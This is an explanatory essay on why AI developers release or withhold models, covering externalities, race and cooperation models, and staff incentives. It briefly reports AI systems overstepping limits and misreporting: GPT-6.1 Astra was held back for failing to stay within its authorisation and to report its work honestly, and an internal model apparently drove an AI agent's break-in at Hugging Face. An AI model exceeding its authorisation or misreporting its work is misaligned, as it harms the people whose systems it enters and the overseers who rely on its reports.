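# Rewarding AI developers for holding back systems that would do more harm than good

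## Why a developer may release what society would rather it held back

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) systems decide who may use each one. Usually they sell it to anyone who will pay. Sometimes, though, a company holds back a system that works and that customers want, because it could harm other people. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, did this on 28 September 2026 with a model named GPT-6.1 Astra. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and for telling users what work it had done, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*.

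Restraint here means a developer's choice to withhold, delay, restrict or withdraw a working AI system because of its likely harm to others. The developer bears much of the loss, in sales and time, while much of the benefit goes to people who may never learn that the system existed. A company that considers only its own gains and losses will therefore tend to practise less restraint than the public would want, though under some conditions it will practise too much.

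### Forms of restraint

A developer can hold back at several points in a system's life.

- Never building: the developer decides against a system before it exists. Chappidi and Singh (2026), in *To Build or Not to Build?*, call this non-development. It sits just outside the definition above, since there is no working system yet to hold back.
- Withholding: the system is finished and nobody outside the company gets it. The company may go on using it for its own work, which is known as internal use.
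- Delaying: the developer still means to release the system, but later. In July 2025 OpenAI postponed an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download) for the second time, to run more safety tests, as PhoneArena's *ChatGPT creator's next big thing is stuck in limbo* reported.
- Limited release: only selected users get the system, as when Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, gave Claude Mythos Preview to a limited set of partners for defensive cybersecurity work in April 2026.
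- Withdrawal: the developer takes back a system already on release. This works only while the system runs on computers the developer controls, because nobody can recall parameters that strangers have copied.

The lines between delay, withholding and limited release are not sharp. Beaumont's *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* (2026) described the GPT-6.1 Astra decision as a delay, while CBS News wrote that OpenAI had chosen not to release the model. An outsider could hardly tell which it was at the time, since a delay is withholding that later ends. Limited release often ends too. By June 2026 Anthropic had put Fable 5, a Mythos-class model, on general sale with new guardrails, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

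When a developer restricts a model because the government ordered or asked it to, it has not freely chosen restraint, even if users see the same result. TechCentral's *US government puts GPT-5.6 behind closed doors* reported two such cases from June 2026. Anthropic disabled Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for all users after the US government ordered it to suspend access for foreign nationals, and OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to vetted partners because the government had asked it to. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers".

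### External harm and who pays for it

If an accountancy firm buys an AI model that adds up badly, it can complain, cancel or sue, so the developer has a strong reason to fix the fault. But when someone uses an image model to make sexual pictures of a neighbour, the neighbour has no contract with the developer and no subscription to cancel. This is an external harm, meaning one that falls on people other than the developer and its paying customers. Economists call such costs externalities, and pollution is the textbook example.

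*Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) lists many harms that AI can impose on others, including job losses, privacy risks, security holes and catastrophic risk. A power company in Ohio told residential customers to expect a $27 increase in their bills in June 2025, partly because of demand from data centres. Only the harm that release would add matters when deciding whether to release a model. The electricity used to train the model doesn't count, because it has already been used whether or not the model is released.

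Developers pay for some of the harm they cause to outsiders. Courts award damages, regulators impose fines, and customers abandon companies with bad reputations. The internalised share is the fraction of the harm to outsiders that the developer pays for in these ways. If a model does $250 million of damage to outsiders and the developer loses $50 million as a result, the internalised share is 20%.

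There are good reasons to expect the share to be well below 100%. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the science written with advisers nominated by more than 30 countries, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) treat the problem as a market failure, because a company's development costs leave out some of the harm its product does to society. They argue that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. They give the example of intimate images made without consent, where the victims bear the psychological and social harm. Liability law could in principle make developers pay for the harm, but Bengio and colleagues think it uncertain whether existing law can do so for general-purpose AI. A victim has to connect the injury to a particular design choice, often without access to the company's records, and responsibility is spread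 over the firm that trained the model, the firm that built an application on it, the business that deployed the application and the person who used it. They add that a cautious firm can lose customers to a less cautious rival. They do not estimate the share.

### Two decision rules

Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, writes the private side of the problem in one line. A laboratory left to itself maximises π − χJ, where π is its profit from a given way of releasing the model, J is the total harm over time (with later harm counting for less) and χ is the internalised share. A planner acting for society weighs all the benefits and all the harm. For a single yes-or-no decision, that comes down to two rules:

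The developer releases if profit − (internalised share × external harm) is above zero.

Society gains if profit + users' surplus − external harm is above zero.

Users' surplus is what a product is worth to its users beyond what they pay for it. Profit includes indirect gains, since a company that gives a model away may still profit by setting a technical standard or by undercutting a competitor's paid product. External harm is an expected value, so a 1% chance of a loss of 25,000 counts as 250.

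Suppose releasing an AI model would earn its developer a profit of 100, give users a surplus of 60 and cause external harm of 250, and that the developer must pay for 20% of that harm (the internalised share). The developer pays 50 and so gains 50 by releasing the model, while society as a whole loses 90 (100 + 60 − 250). If the developer's payment goes to the people harmed, the developer is up 50, its users are up 60, and everyone else is down 200. The developer therefore releases the model, even if nobody at the company is wicked or careless. To change that decision, someone would have to offer the developer more than 50 to hold the model back, or raise the internalised share.

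| Internalised share | Developer pays | Developer's gain from releasing | Developer's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 100 | Release |
| 20% | 50 | 50 | Release |
| 40% | 100 | 0 | Indifferent |
| 60% | 150 | −50 | Hold back |

The developer's choice changes at a 40% share, which is its profit divided by the harm. Society loses 90 from a release in every row, because raising the share changes who bears the harm but not its size.

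A share of 40% is not right in general. If the profit and the surplus stay fixed and the harm varies, society wants the model released only if the harm is below 160. At a share of 20%, the developer will release any model that does less than 500 of harm, including those between 160 and 500 that society would rather it held back. At 40% that range is narrower, but the developer still releases a model that does 200 of harm, and society loses 40. At 62.5% the developer releases exactly the models that society wants released. Above 62.5% it holds back too many. A developer that pays for all the harm will refuse to release a model that does 130 of harm, even though release would leave society 30 better off, because the developer collects only part of the benefit.

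One simplification in both rules is that they value an unreleased model at zero, although such a model can still do damage. In July 2026 an AI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others. According to Commey, OpenAI's own investigation identified an internal-only research model as the main driver. "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. If internal use of the invented model did 30 of harm to outsiders and brought no benefit, holding it back would leave society better off by 60 instead of 90. Mills's sources were more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies and beyond. Some thought the most advanced models should stay in-house, and others wanted the companies to stop training new ones.

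The rules also assume that the developer knows how large the harm is. A developer that estimates the harm at 80 when it is really 250 will release the model even if it expects to pay for all of the harm. A company that has to pay for a large share of the harm has more reason to look for it, but may still not find it.

Private and social interests can also diverge long before release. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) models investors deciding how much AI capacity to build. Each investor takes wages and the general level of risk as given. But when all of them build more, wages and risk change, which encourages more misbehaviour by the AI agents, called diversion in the paper. A planner who counts that effect sees a lower return on each extra unit of capacity than the investors do. The result is theoretical and depends on the model's conditions, but it suggests that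 a rule applied only at release would come late.

### When holding back is the mistake

A developer that decides against a general release can often sell the model to a few customers at a high price, rather than earn nothing, as assumed so far. Commey points out that controlled access protects subscription revenue, keeps users dependent and gives the developer data on how those users work. The developer gets these benefits whether or not the restriction makes anyone safer.

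Suppose the general release of a different model would bring the developer a profit of 100, with users' surplus of 60 and external harm of 50. Society would gain 110, and the developer, if it bears 20% of the harm, would gain 90. Selling the same model only to a few large firms would bring a profit of 110, with users' surplus of 10 and harm of 30. The developer would then gain 104 and society 90. The developer therefore picks the limited release, which leaves society 20 worse off than general release would, even though the company can truthfully say that it has reduced the harm.

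The users left out may include people who would have used the model to protect others, for instance by finding and fixing security holes. A developer that earns nothing from that protection has no commercial reason to take it into account. Commey concludes that a developer's own ranking of its options is "a poor proxy for the social one", and this holds whether the developer is releasing too much or too little.

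### Why motives are hard to read

Whether a decision counts as restraint depends on the reason for it, which is the part outsiders see least well. For example, in the document it published with Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic attributed the limited release to the model's large increase in capabilities. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later defended the company's record by saying that it had held Mythos back for four months.

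Anthropic also had a commercial reason to go slowly. In a draft announcement made public by accident and quoted by the technology news site The Information, the company described Mythos as very expensive to serve and said it would have to make the model "much more efficient before any general release". In April, Fortune (2026) reported outages, caps on use at peak hours and widespread speculation that Anthropic was short of computing power. Others suspected that Anthropic was seeking publicity. Marcus, in *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, summed up seven years of such announcements as "Scare, hype, release. And repeat." In Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower*, the analyst Ben Thompson was sympathetic to that suspicion, noting that a version of Mythos with guardrails went on public sale two months after the warning.

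The draft is the best evidence of a second motive, because Anthropic didn't mean anyone to read it, but it doesn't show that the safety motive was false. The two months could have gone into building guardrails or into cutting costs. The motives can also work together. The earlier example had a model with a profit of 100 and external harm of 250. If a shortage of computing power cuts the profit to 40, a developer with a share of 20% loses 10 by releasing the model, so it holds back. It would have released the model if computing power had been plentiful or if the model had been harmless, so neither motive alone is the real reason. Once computing power gets cheaper, the developer in this example will release the model, which will leave society worse off.

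Fear of lawsuits rises with the harm a system would do, unlike a shortage of computing power or a wish for publicity, because lawsuits make the developer bear part of that harm (the internalised share). A company may also hold back to avoid losses of its own that have little to do with harm to outsiders. Choi (2026), in *The Security Cost of Intelligence*, models a business deciding how widely to use AI when a break-in would be costly, and finds that where potential losses are high and controls are weak, a more capable system can lead the business to use less AI.

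Chappidi and Singh studied how often ethical concerns stop AI projects, and got very different answers from two sources. Ethical concerns contributed to 81 of 91 cases of abandonment drawn from a public database of AI incidents. In 17 cases from a survey of practitioners (five of them projects that the respondents thought should have stopped but didn't), ethical concerns figured in only 3, while technical difficulties figured in 14 and lack of resources in 9. The database collects controversies, so ethical concerns are bound to be common in it, and the survey is tiny. Few of the systems in either source resemble a frontier model. Still, the survey gives some idea of what happens in projects that never make the news, and in it practical problems were much more common than ethical concerns.

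The reasons a developer gives can also make a decision look less principled than it may have been. When Stanford University took down Alpaca, a language model criticized for producing misinformation, the only reason its spokesperson discussed in the public statement was the cost of running it.

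## What competition adds to the cost of delay

A company with no rivals that holds back a finished model for three months loses little more than a quarter's sales of that model, because it can still sell to the same customers afterward. If it has rivals, some of those customers will have switched to a rival by then. Somebody else may also have released a similar model, causing the harm the company wanted to prevent.

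### How rivals raise the price of waiting

The most detailed evidence from inside one developer is Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October 2026 before selling shares to the public. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that about 80% of the company's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay according to use, and that many contracts let these customers cut back or quit with little or no notice.

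Anthropic tells investors in a draft of its prospectus that new models drive usage and therefore revenue, Wang and Soni reported for Reuters. The company calls a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases "inherent to remaining at the frontier of AI development". More than 80% of its revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*.

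A six-month pause wouldn't necessarily cost Anthropic 80% of its sales, because many customers who switched to the newest Claude would have stayed with the old one if nobody had offered anything better. The third quarter of 2026 is a better guide to the cost of falling behind. Zvi Mowshowitz, in his newsletter thezvi, judged that Anthropic's models lagged rivals' in practical quality during those months, and quarterly revenue growth fell from 145% to 45%, though some people attributed the slowdown to the season. Growth of 45% in three months is still fast, but the valuation that investors had in mind fell from $2 trillion in mid-August to around $1.3 trillion.

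Lost sales also leave a developer with less money to train its next model, and if that model is worse as a result, the developer will sell less again. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that at least $5.9 billion of the $8.95 billion Anthropic spent on computing in the first half of 2026 went to training, research and its own use of Claude. After paying to run Claude for customers, the company kept about 85 cents of each dollar of revenue. Anthropic does have a cushion against lost sales, since it held about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June.

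A developer must pay for the computing it has committed to buy whether or not it releases a model. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that by 30 September 2026 Anthropic had committed to spend about $895 billion, nearly all of it on computing. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* gives a slightly later total of $901 billion, with about half due through 2030. That half averages nearly $9 billion a month, while the company's revenue averaged $5.7 billion a month in the third quarter. An earlier draft of the prospectus covered $518 billion of this spending. Reuters' *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* reports that about 80% of that sum either could not be canceled or was owed regardless of usage. The company wrote, "If our actual spend falls short, we must pay Google the difference."

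Some of the commitments are looser. Either side can cancel Anthropic's agreement with SpaceXAI, worth up to $120.5 billion, at 90 days' notice once an initial period ends in early 2027, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*. Holding back a model needn't leave chips idle either. Anthropic told investors that customers want more computing than it can supply, so it could use the spare chips to serve existing models or do research. The company must keep revenue growing over several years to pay its bills, but they are a weaker reason to release a particular model this month.

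Anthropic also warned investors, as Hürriyet Daily News reported, that its precautions might make its models improve more slowly than those of less careful rivals. It had already delayed the initial training of one advanced model by more than a month to improve its protection against theft. But these warnings come from the risk section of a prospectus, which lists 88 risks. Lawyers write such sections to be exhaustive because investors can sue over a risk that the company left out. The warnings are therefore good evidence that the pressures exist, but they are of little help in judging how large those pressures are.

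A rival's release can also make restraint pointless. In the earlier example of a model that would do 250 of external harm, society gained 90 if the developer held it back. Suppose there is a 60% chance that a rival will release a substitute (a system that gives users much the same ability), and that a single release causes all the harm and all the benefit. The expected gain from holding back then falls to 36. If the rival is certain to release, the gain falls to zero, though the developer still gives up its profit.

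Any developer can argue that a rival will release a similar system anyway, which makes the argument dangerous. Two companies that each expect the other to release will both release, even if each would have preferred that neither did. The argument also tends to overstate how little holding back achieves. A rival's system is seldom an exact substitute, a second seller lowers prices and adds users, and a rival that releases three months later gives the public three months to prepare.

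### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how much safety competing teams would give up to finish first. In the model, n teams race to build a powerful AI. Each team receives a random capability between 0 and µ, then picks a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins.

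The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everybody. A team that loses to a successful rival gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Skill matters more when µ is larger. Dropping every precaution adds 1 to a team's score, so when µ is small a reckless team can overtake a much more capable one.

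If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, a team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning rather than losing is worth s × e to it, because it gets s on average if it wins and s(1 − e) if an equally careful rival does. But it would have won one race in n anyway, and in those races it now runs an extra ε risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance at s = µ/(en), where no team can do better by changing only its own safety. The chance of disaster is then 1 − µ/(en), or zero if µ is at least en.

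Armstrong and colleagues derived similar formulas for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Setting µ to 1 gives these chances of disaster:

| Enmity | What teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% |
| 1 | Their own capability | 67% | 83% |
| 1 | Everyone's capability | 67% | 83% |
| 0.5 | Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
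| 0.5 | Their own capability | 56% | 72% |
| 0.5 | Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

More teams make the race more dangerous in every row. Elsewhere in the model, though, extra teams can make it safer when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability, because only weak teams then take risks and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. Less enmity makes the race much safer.

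Teams are less safe when they know each other's capability. If everyone's capability is public, the leading team can be only as safe as its lead allows. With two teams and e = 1, the average lead is one third, so the leader's safety averages one third and the chance of disaster is two thirds. Teams that know nothing about capability can't tell when a rival is close behind, and they settle on a safety level of one half. AI developers today publish test scores with almost every release, so their situation is closer to the public case.

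In this model, a team that causes a disaster loses everything it hoped to win, but teams still cut corners. Raising the internalised share would therefore not remove the danger by itself, because teams cut corners partly for fear of losing to a competitor.

The model has one finishing line and one winner, whereas AI companies have so far overtaken each other every few months. It also concerns precautions taken while building a system, so it applies only loosely to a finished product held back from sale. The percentages are illustrative. Only the direction of each effect carries over, and even that depends on how much being first is worth.

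### What makes cooperation likelier

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, asked when competing companies would all take care, which in their account includes delaying a release until there is evidence that it is safe. They reduce the problem to two companies, each of which either cooperates or defects. Write p for the chance that one company gives to the other cooperating. Let a be what it gets if both cooperate, b if it cooperates alone, c if it defects alone and d if both defect. It should cooperate when

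p × a + (1 − p) × b > p × c + (1 − p) × d.

Their five factors correspond to the five letters. High trust means a high p, and shared upside means a high a. Low exposure means a company doesn't lose much by cooperating alone, so b is not too low. Low advantage means c, the reward for defecting while the other company cooperates, is small. Shared downside means d is low, because both companies suffer when neither takes care.

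Suppose two labs are deciding whether to hold back similar models. Each gets 6 if both hold back (a) and 2 if both release (d). If only one releases, it gets 8 (c) and the other gets 0 (b). Each lab does better by releasing whatever the other does, even if it fully trusts the other to hold back. Yet both would prefer 6 each to 2 each. In the table, the payoffs change one at a time, and earlier changes are kept.

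| Factor | Change | Lab holds back if p is above |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | None | No value is enough |
| Low advantage | c falls from 8 to 5 | 67% |
| Low exposure | b rises from 0 to 1 | 50% |
| Shared upside | a rises from 6 to 7 | 33% |
| Shared downside | d falls from 2 to 1.5 | 20% |

With all four changes, a lab should hold back even if it thinks there is only a one-in-four chance that its rival will. Trust becomes useful once the payoffs make holding back the better choice for a lab whose rival also holds back. Better payoffs can also create trust, because each lab can see that the other has less reason to cheat.

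Anthropic's position in 2026 resembles the top row more than the bottom one. Because its customers can leave without notice, holding back alone is costly and releasing alone is profitable. Wang and Soni noted that the company released a new version of its Opus model ten days after its chief executive published an essay in favour of pacing, the industry's word for slowing development or release so that safety work can keep up. Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic, which had already dropped a promise to pause, would accept outside evaluators by itself but would slow down only if the whole industry did. That position may be self-serving, but it also follows from the inequality for a company with a low p and a high c.

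There are reasons to be more hopeful than the table suggests. Companies face the same choice repeatedly, so one that cheats now can expect retaliation later. Askell and colleagues also point to drug companies, which gain a lot from reaching the market early but don't usually race to the bottom on safety. They think this is most likely because regulation, liability and customers make drug companies pay for more of the harm they do. But real companies can cooperate to varying degrees, and a rival may be unable to tell whether a lab is keeping its word.

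Openness would help with that, because a company that reveals what it is doing is easier to trust. But in the race model, knowing how close the rivals are makes the race more dangerous. A lab could build trust without adding to this danger by letting outsiders check its precautions but not revealing how capable its next model is. This is hard in practice, because a serious safety test usually measures what the model can do.

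### One release is enough

Rivals would cause trouble even if none of them cared about money. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called this problem the unilateralist's curse in a 2016 paper. It arises when several people can each take an action that affects everyone, and each decides independently, based on whether they think it would do good. The action happens if the most optimistic person favours it, and that person is the most likely to have overestimated its value.

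Suppose five labs each have the model from the earlier example, whose release would leave society 90 worse off. Each lab wants only what is best for society but has to estimate the effect of release, with errors that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 70. Each lab then has a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that release would do good. The chance that all five hold back is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so the chance that at least one releases is 41%. With ten labs it is 65%. To reduce the risk that any of the five releases to 10%, each would have to cut its own chance of error to about 2%.

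This calculation treats the labs' mistakes as independent. If the labs read the same test results and share the same blind spots, they will tend to be wrong together, and the figure falls back towards 10%. Commercial pressure raises the figure by making each lab more willing to believe that release is safe.

A lab can allow for the curse without talking to anyone. If it wants to release its model and sees that four other labs with similar models have not released theirs, that is some evidence that its own estimate is too high. The labs could also vote, and requiring a majority of the five for release would reduce the chance of a mistaken release to below 1%. If every lab had a veto, however, the most pessimistic lab would decide, and useful systems would stay unreleased.

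### What Google and Anthropic lost by waiting

Something close to this happened in 2022, when at least three companies had a working chatbot and two of them were holding theirs back.

Google presented LaMDA, a language model built for conversation, in May 2021. The Wall Street Journal later reported that two Google engineers, Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, had been pressing the company to let the public use their chatbot, and that executives refused because they thought it fell short of the company's standards for safety and fairness. Both engineers left that year and founded a chatbot company, Character.AI. Google let small groups try a restricted version of LaMDA in August 2022, and OpenAI released ChatGPT to the public on 30 November.

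Google's managers declared a "code red", according to the New York Times. On 6 February 2023 the company announced Bard, a chatbot built on LaMDA, in an advertisement where it got a fact about a space telescope wrong. Two days later Google's parent company, Alphabet, lost about $100 billion in market value. Bloomberg later reported that employees who tested Bard had called it a "pathological liar", and that one had begged the company not to launch it. Google opened Bard to the public in the United States and Britain in March.

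The $100 billion loss, which people often attribute to Google's caution, came from investors reacting to new competition from Microsoft and to a launch that Google botched by hurrying. The clearer losses from waiting were the two engineers and the lead. In 2024 Google reportedly paid about $2.7 billion in a deal that licensed Character.AI's technology and brought Shazeer back. ChatGPT became the name that people used for chatbots in general. Google's main business did not suffer as its managers had feared, and search revenue rose from about $162 billion in 2022 to about $175 billion in 2023. Google waited partly out of concern for the public, but also to protect its reputation for reliable answers and its very profitable search engine, both of which a chatbot threatened.

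In its March 2023 essay *Core Views on AI Safety*, Anthropic wrote that it had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and had chosen to use it for safety research rather than release it, as part of a policy of not speeding up progress in AI capabilities. The company began selling Claude in the first quarter of 2023, once the gap between Claude and what the public could already use had narrowed. This was about a year after training and over three months after ChatGPT's release.

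Anthropic earned $41 million in 2023. According to *Frontier Model Competition Is Wide Open as Anthropic Closes the Gap* (Weber and Renbarger, 2025), its revenue was running at about $1 billion a year at the start of 2025, while OpenAI's had reached $5.5 billion. Nobody can say how much of that gap came from Anthropic's delay in releasing Claude. OpenAI also had Microsoft's money and a consumer product. ChatGPT's success surprised even OpenAI, so Claude might have drawn little attention if it had been released in mid-2022.

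The public's gain is easier to bound. Anthropic's restraint postponed the rush by at most roughly half a year, and only if an earlier release of Claude would have set it off as ChatGPT did.

### How late entrants caught up

Anthropic's later history suggests that a company can be late and still succeed. The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO* reported that Anthropic had already passed OpenAI in valuation when it filed in June 2026. Google also recovered, and no paid model from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google has stayed on top for long. Askell and colleagues noted in 2019 that a company that enters late can learn from the leader's research, knows more about what customers want and faces less uncertainty about regulation. They wrote that if being first is worth little, companies have less reason to race to the bottom on safety.

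These examples come from companies that survived, though. Anthropic had raised $141 billion by the middle of 2026, and Google could pay for its recovery with search advertising revenue. A smaller company that gave up a year's lead might not have found the money to recover, and would then be missing from a comparison of today's leaders. Waiting may also do a company more harm now than it did in 2022, when Anthropic had no large customer base to lose and far smaller computing bills.

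Restraint also achieves less when competitors catch up quickly. Models that anyone can download trail the best closed ones by about four months on average, according to Epoch AI research figures cited by Hürriyet Daily News. A developer that delays a release by four months can probably regain its position. But if it delays by a year, a downloadable substitute will on average have been available for eight months, and the substitute's maker cannot recall it.

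## How companies judge and pay the people who decide on releases

Competition puts pressure on the company as a whole, but individuals decide when a product is ready, and they also consider their own careers. Technology companies seldom reward them for stopping or slowing a product. Staff who talk to researchers mostly say that people who launch products get promoted and that anyone who argues for a delay takes a personal risk. Microsoft has tied some of its bonuses to security since 2024, but the sums are small and it did not design the scheme for decisions about releasing AI models.

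### From a launch date to a promotion

*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews with 25 people, most of whom worked or had worked on AI ethics at technology companies. Interviewees described leaders who set launch dates to beat investors' expectations. Product managers, who control a product's schedule and budget, then resisted any advice that threatened the date. Companies also gave teams a headline target, such as revenue or monthly users, and judged and promoted people by how much they contributed to it. At large technology companies, a promotion usually also brings a bigger bonus and share grant, so someone can lose all three over a missed launch.

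In *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, Smith, Luka and colleagues (2026) report hearing much the same from product managers who use generative AI or build it into products. One said that "promotions and rewards are very tied to shipping stuff".

Suppose a product manager can launch on time or take three more months to remove a 5% chance of $10 million in damage to outsiders. Launching on time raises her chance of promotion from 20% to 50%, and promotion is worth $100,000 to her, so she gains $30,000 on average. If the damage happens, there is a one-in-four chance that anyone still connects it with her, which would cost her $200,000. That risk costs her $2,500 on average, so launching on time leaves her $27,500 better off.

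The expected damage is $500,000, and she bears 0.5% of it. If her employer had to pay for 20% of the damage, it would expect to pay $100,000. If the earlier launch would earn the company only $60,000, the company would want her to wait, but she would still prefer to launch. Staff incentives can therefore lead to releases that are bad even for the company.

It may also be unclear whose job it is to stop a launch. Engineers and ethics staff tend to see product managers as the gatekeepers, but the managers Smith and colleagues interviewed thought their superiors or specialist teams made that decision. One manager assumed that colleagues had already approved a tool as responsible by the time it reached him.

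### What happens to a decision not to launch

Managers can point to the users and revenue from a launch in a review, but if they decide not to launch, they miss a deadline and the harm they prevented doesn't appear in anyone's figures. Ali and colleagues interviewed a former intern at a company that made its money by keeping users engaged. His team had to prove that the company would lose more money by leaving its platform alone than by slowing it down. He said he never saw proof that strong while he was there.

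Better data would help less than one might expect. If a manager rightly stops 20 products that each have a 5% chance of doing serious harm, about 19 of them would have done none. The person writing a review may not even know why a project stopped, because managers can change often. The same intern had three bosses in three months because the company kept reorganising its teams.

In *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2021) found the same gap in 26 interviews at 19 organisations in late 2019. Eleven interviewees did their responsible AI work as volunteers, outside their official jobs, and one said that many volunteers had trouble fitting it into their performance evaluations. Most interviewees said their employers measured them on work that brought in revenue.

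### How good the evidence is

The broadest account, *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026), reviews 161 studies published between 2019 and August 2025. More than 120 of them mentioned that companies give responsible AI work lower priority than other AI development. Several reported that leaders objected when such work cost money or delayed a launch.

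That count shows how common the complaint is among the people researchers interviewed, not how many companies deserve it. Interviews were the main method in 106 of the studies, with an average of 27 people each, and only two studies ran controlled experiments. People whose job is to raise concerns are also more likely than most to notice when managers ignore them. Still, the complaint has persisted across many research teams' studies from 2019 to 2025, so it is hard to attribute to a few unhappy employees.

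Smith and colleagues interviewed 25 product managers in the United States and surveyed 303 people in product-management jobs, about half of them in the United States. About 37% of those surveyed named a lack of incentives as an obstacle to using generative AI responsibly, though 77% named confusion about what responsibility means. People who reported clear incentives at work were more likely to have taken six of the eight precautions in the survey, including audits and adversarial testing, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. Incentives had no statistically clear link with the other two, protecting private data and being open about how a system works, which one person can often do with little effort.

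This fits the idea that incentives matter most when a precaution takes time and needs other people's help. But the survey had no question about delaying a product, the most costly precaution. The research, which Google funded, also relied on self-reports, and a careful employer may both offer incentives and encourage precautions in other ways.

Very little of this evidence can be traced to the companies that train the most capable models. The interviewees' employers are anonymous, and many were banks, manufacturers or entertainment companies. Most of the research also concerns fairness, privacy and transparency, rather than models that could help someone break into computer systems. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a legal paper about frontier AI companies, claims that their managers are likely to put short-term revenue growth ahead of long-term safety. That is a reasonable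 inference from how other companies behave, but nobody has published a study of promotions inside OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind that would show whether it is true.

Frontier companies might differ in either direction. Some of their staff joined because they worried about AI, and senior safety staff sometimes play a visible part in release decisions, as when OpenAI's head of safety systems explained why GPT-6.1 Astra had fallen short. But a major model brings in far more money than a new feature in a banking app, so the person who delays it has to justify more lost revenue.

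### Companies that reward caution

Deng and colleagues found that some companies have started counting good documentation of AI systems towards staff performance targets since the early interviews. In 2019, Rakova and colleagues had already heard of a few organisations that rewarded employees for taking risks for the public good. But these are rewards for careful work, and a person can document a model thoroughly without holding it back.

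Managers can also treat a cancelled project as an achievement. Astro Teller, who runs X, Alphabet's laboratory for speculative inventions, said in a 2016 TED talk that X had promoted people for ending their own projects and had paid bonuses to everyone on their teams. These rewards served X's own interests, because it wanted to stop spending money on ideas that wouldn't work. A company has less reason to pay staff for cancelling a product that would make money but harm other people.

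Microsoft has gone furthest in tying executive pay to something like safety. After a series of security breaches, it made cybersecurity one third of the individual performance evaluation that counts toward each senior leader's bonus from 1 July 2024, according to HR Brew's *Why Microsoft is tying performance and compensation to cybersecurity efforts* (2024). The board's compensation committee reviews the cybersecurity work and considers an independent outsider's opinion, as ITPro's *Microsoft was slammed for its lax cyber security practices* reported. All other employees have a security goal in their performance reviews, according to Computer Weekly's *Secure Future Initiative reveals Microsoft staff focus*.

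The sums tied to security are small beside the rest of an executive's pay. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, received $96.5 million for the year to June 2025, the first year of the scheme. According to *Microsoft-Aktie dreht auf*, an article on the German site finanzen.net, $84.2 million of that was shares and $9.5 million was a cash bonus. Financial targets decided 70% of the bonus, and an assessment of operational performance decided the rest. If security made up a third of that assessment, it determined about $1.1 million, or a little over 1% of Nadella's pay. For other executives, the assessment decided half of the bonus, so security decided about a sixth.

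Nadella's pay package fell to $90.6 million the following year. A 5% drop in revenue from Xbox content helped reduce his cash bonus (Constantin, 2026, *Microsoft says Stripe’s Collison brings ‘deep expertise in technology’*).

The scheme also concerns the security of everything Microsoft sells, and an executive can do well under it without delaying any product. In June 2024, Microsoft postponed Recall, a Windows feature that used AI to search snapshots of a user's screen, after security researchers criticised it. The new bonus rule had not yet taken effect, so public criticism is a more likely explanation for the delay than pay.

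Shareholders could press for stronger schemes, but none of the four proposals from Microsoft's investors would change what executives earn for holding a product back. Shareholders will vote on the proposals, and on Nadella's pay, on 8 December 2026. *Microsoft Aktie* (2026) lists the proposals' subjects as climate disclosures, human rights checks, data operations in conflict zones and splitting the jobs of chairman and chief executive. The human rights proposal comes closest to the harms of AI. In it, investors ask for a report on whether Microsoft's checks are effective, including whether customers misuse its AI and cloud services, according to Investor Advocates for Social Justice's *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026). The proposal won over 26% of the vote in 2025.

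### Staff who can block a launch

An employee who can stop a launch doesn't have to persuade a product manager whose promotion depends on that launch. Some companies have moved toward giving employees this power. Deng and colleagues describe companies that check AI tools against risk thresholds before using them and have set up oversight boards drawn from several departments. Frontier developers' safety frameworks also let executives or boards delay a release.

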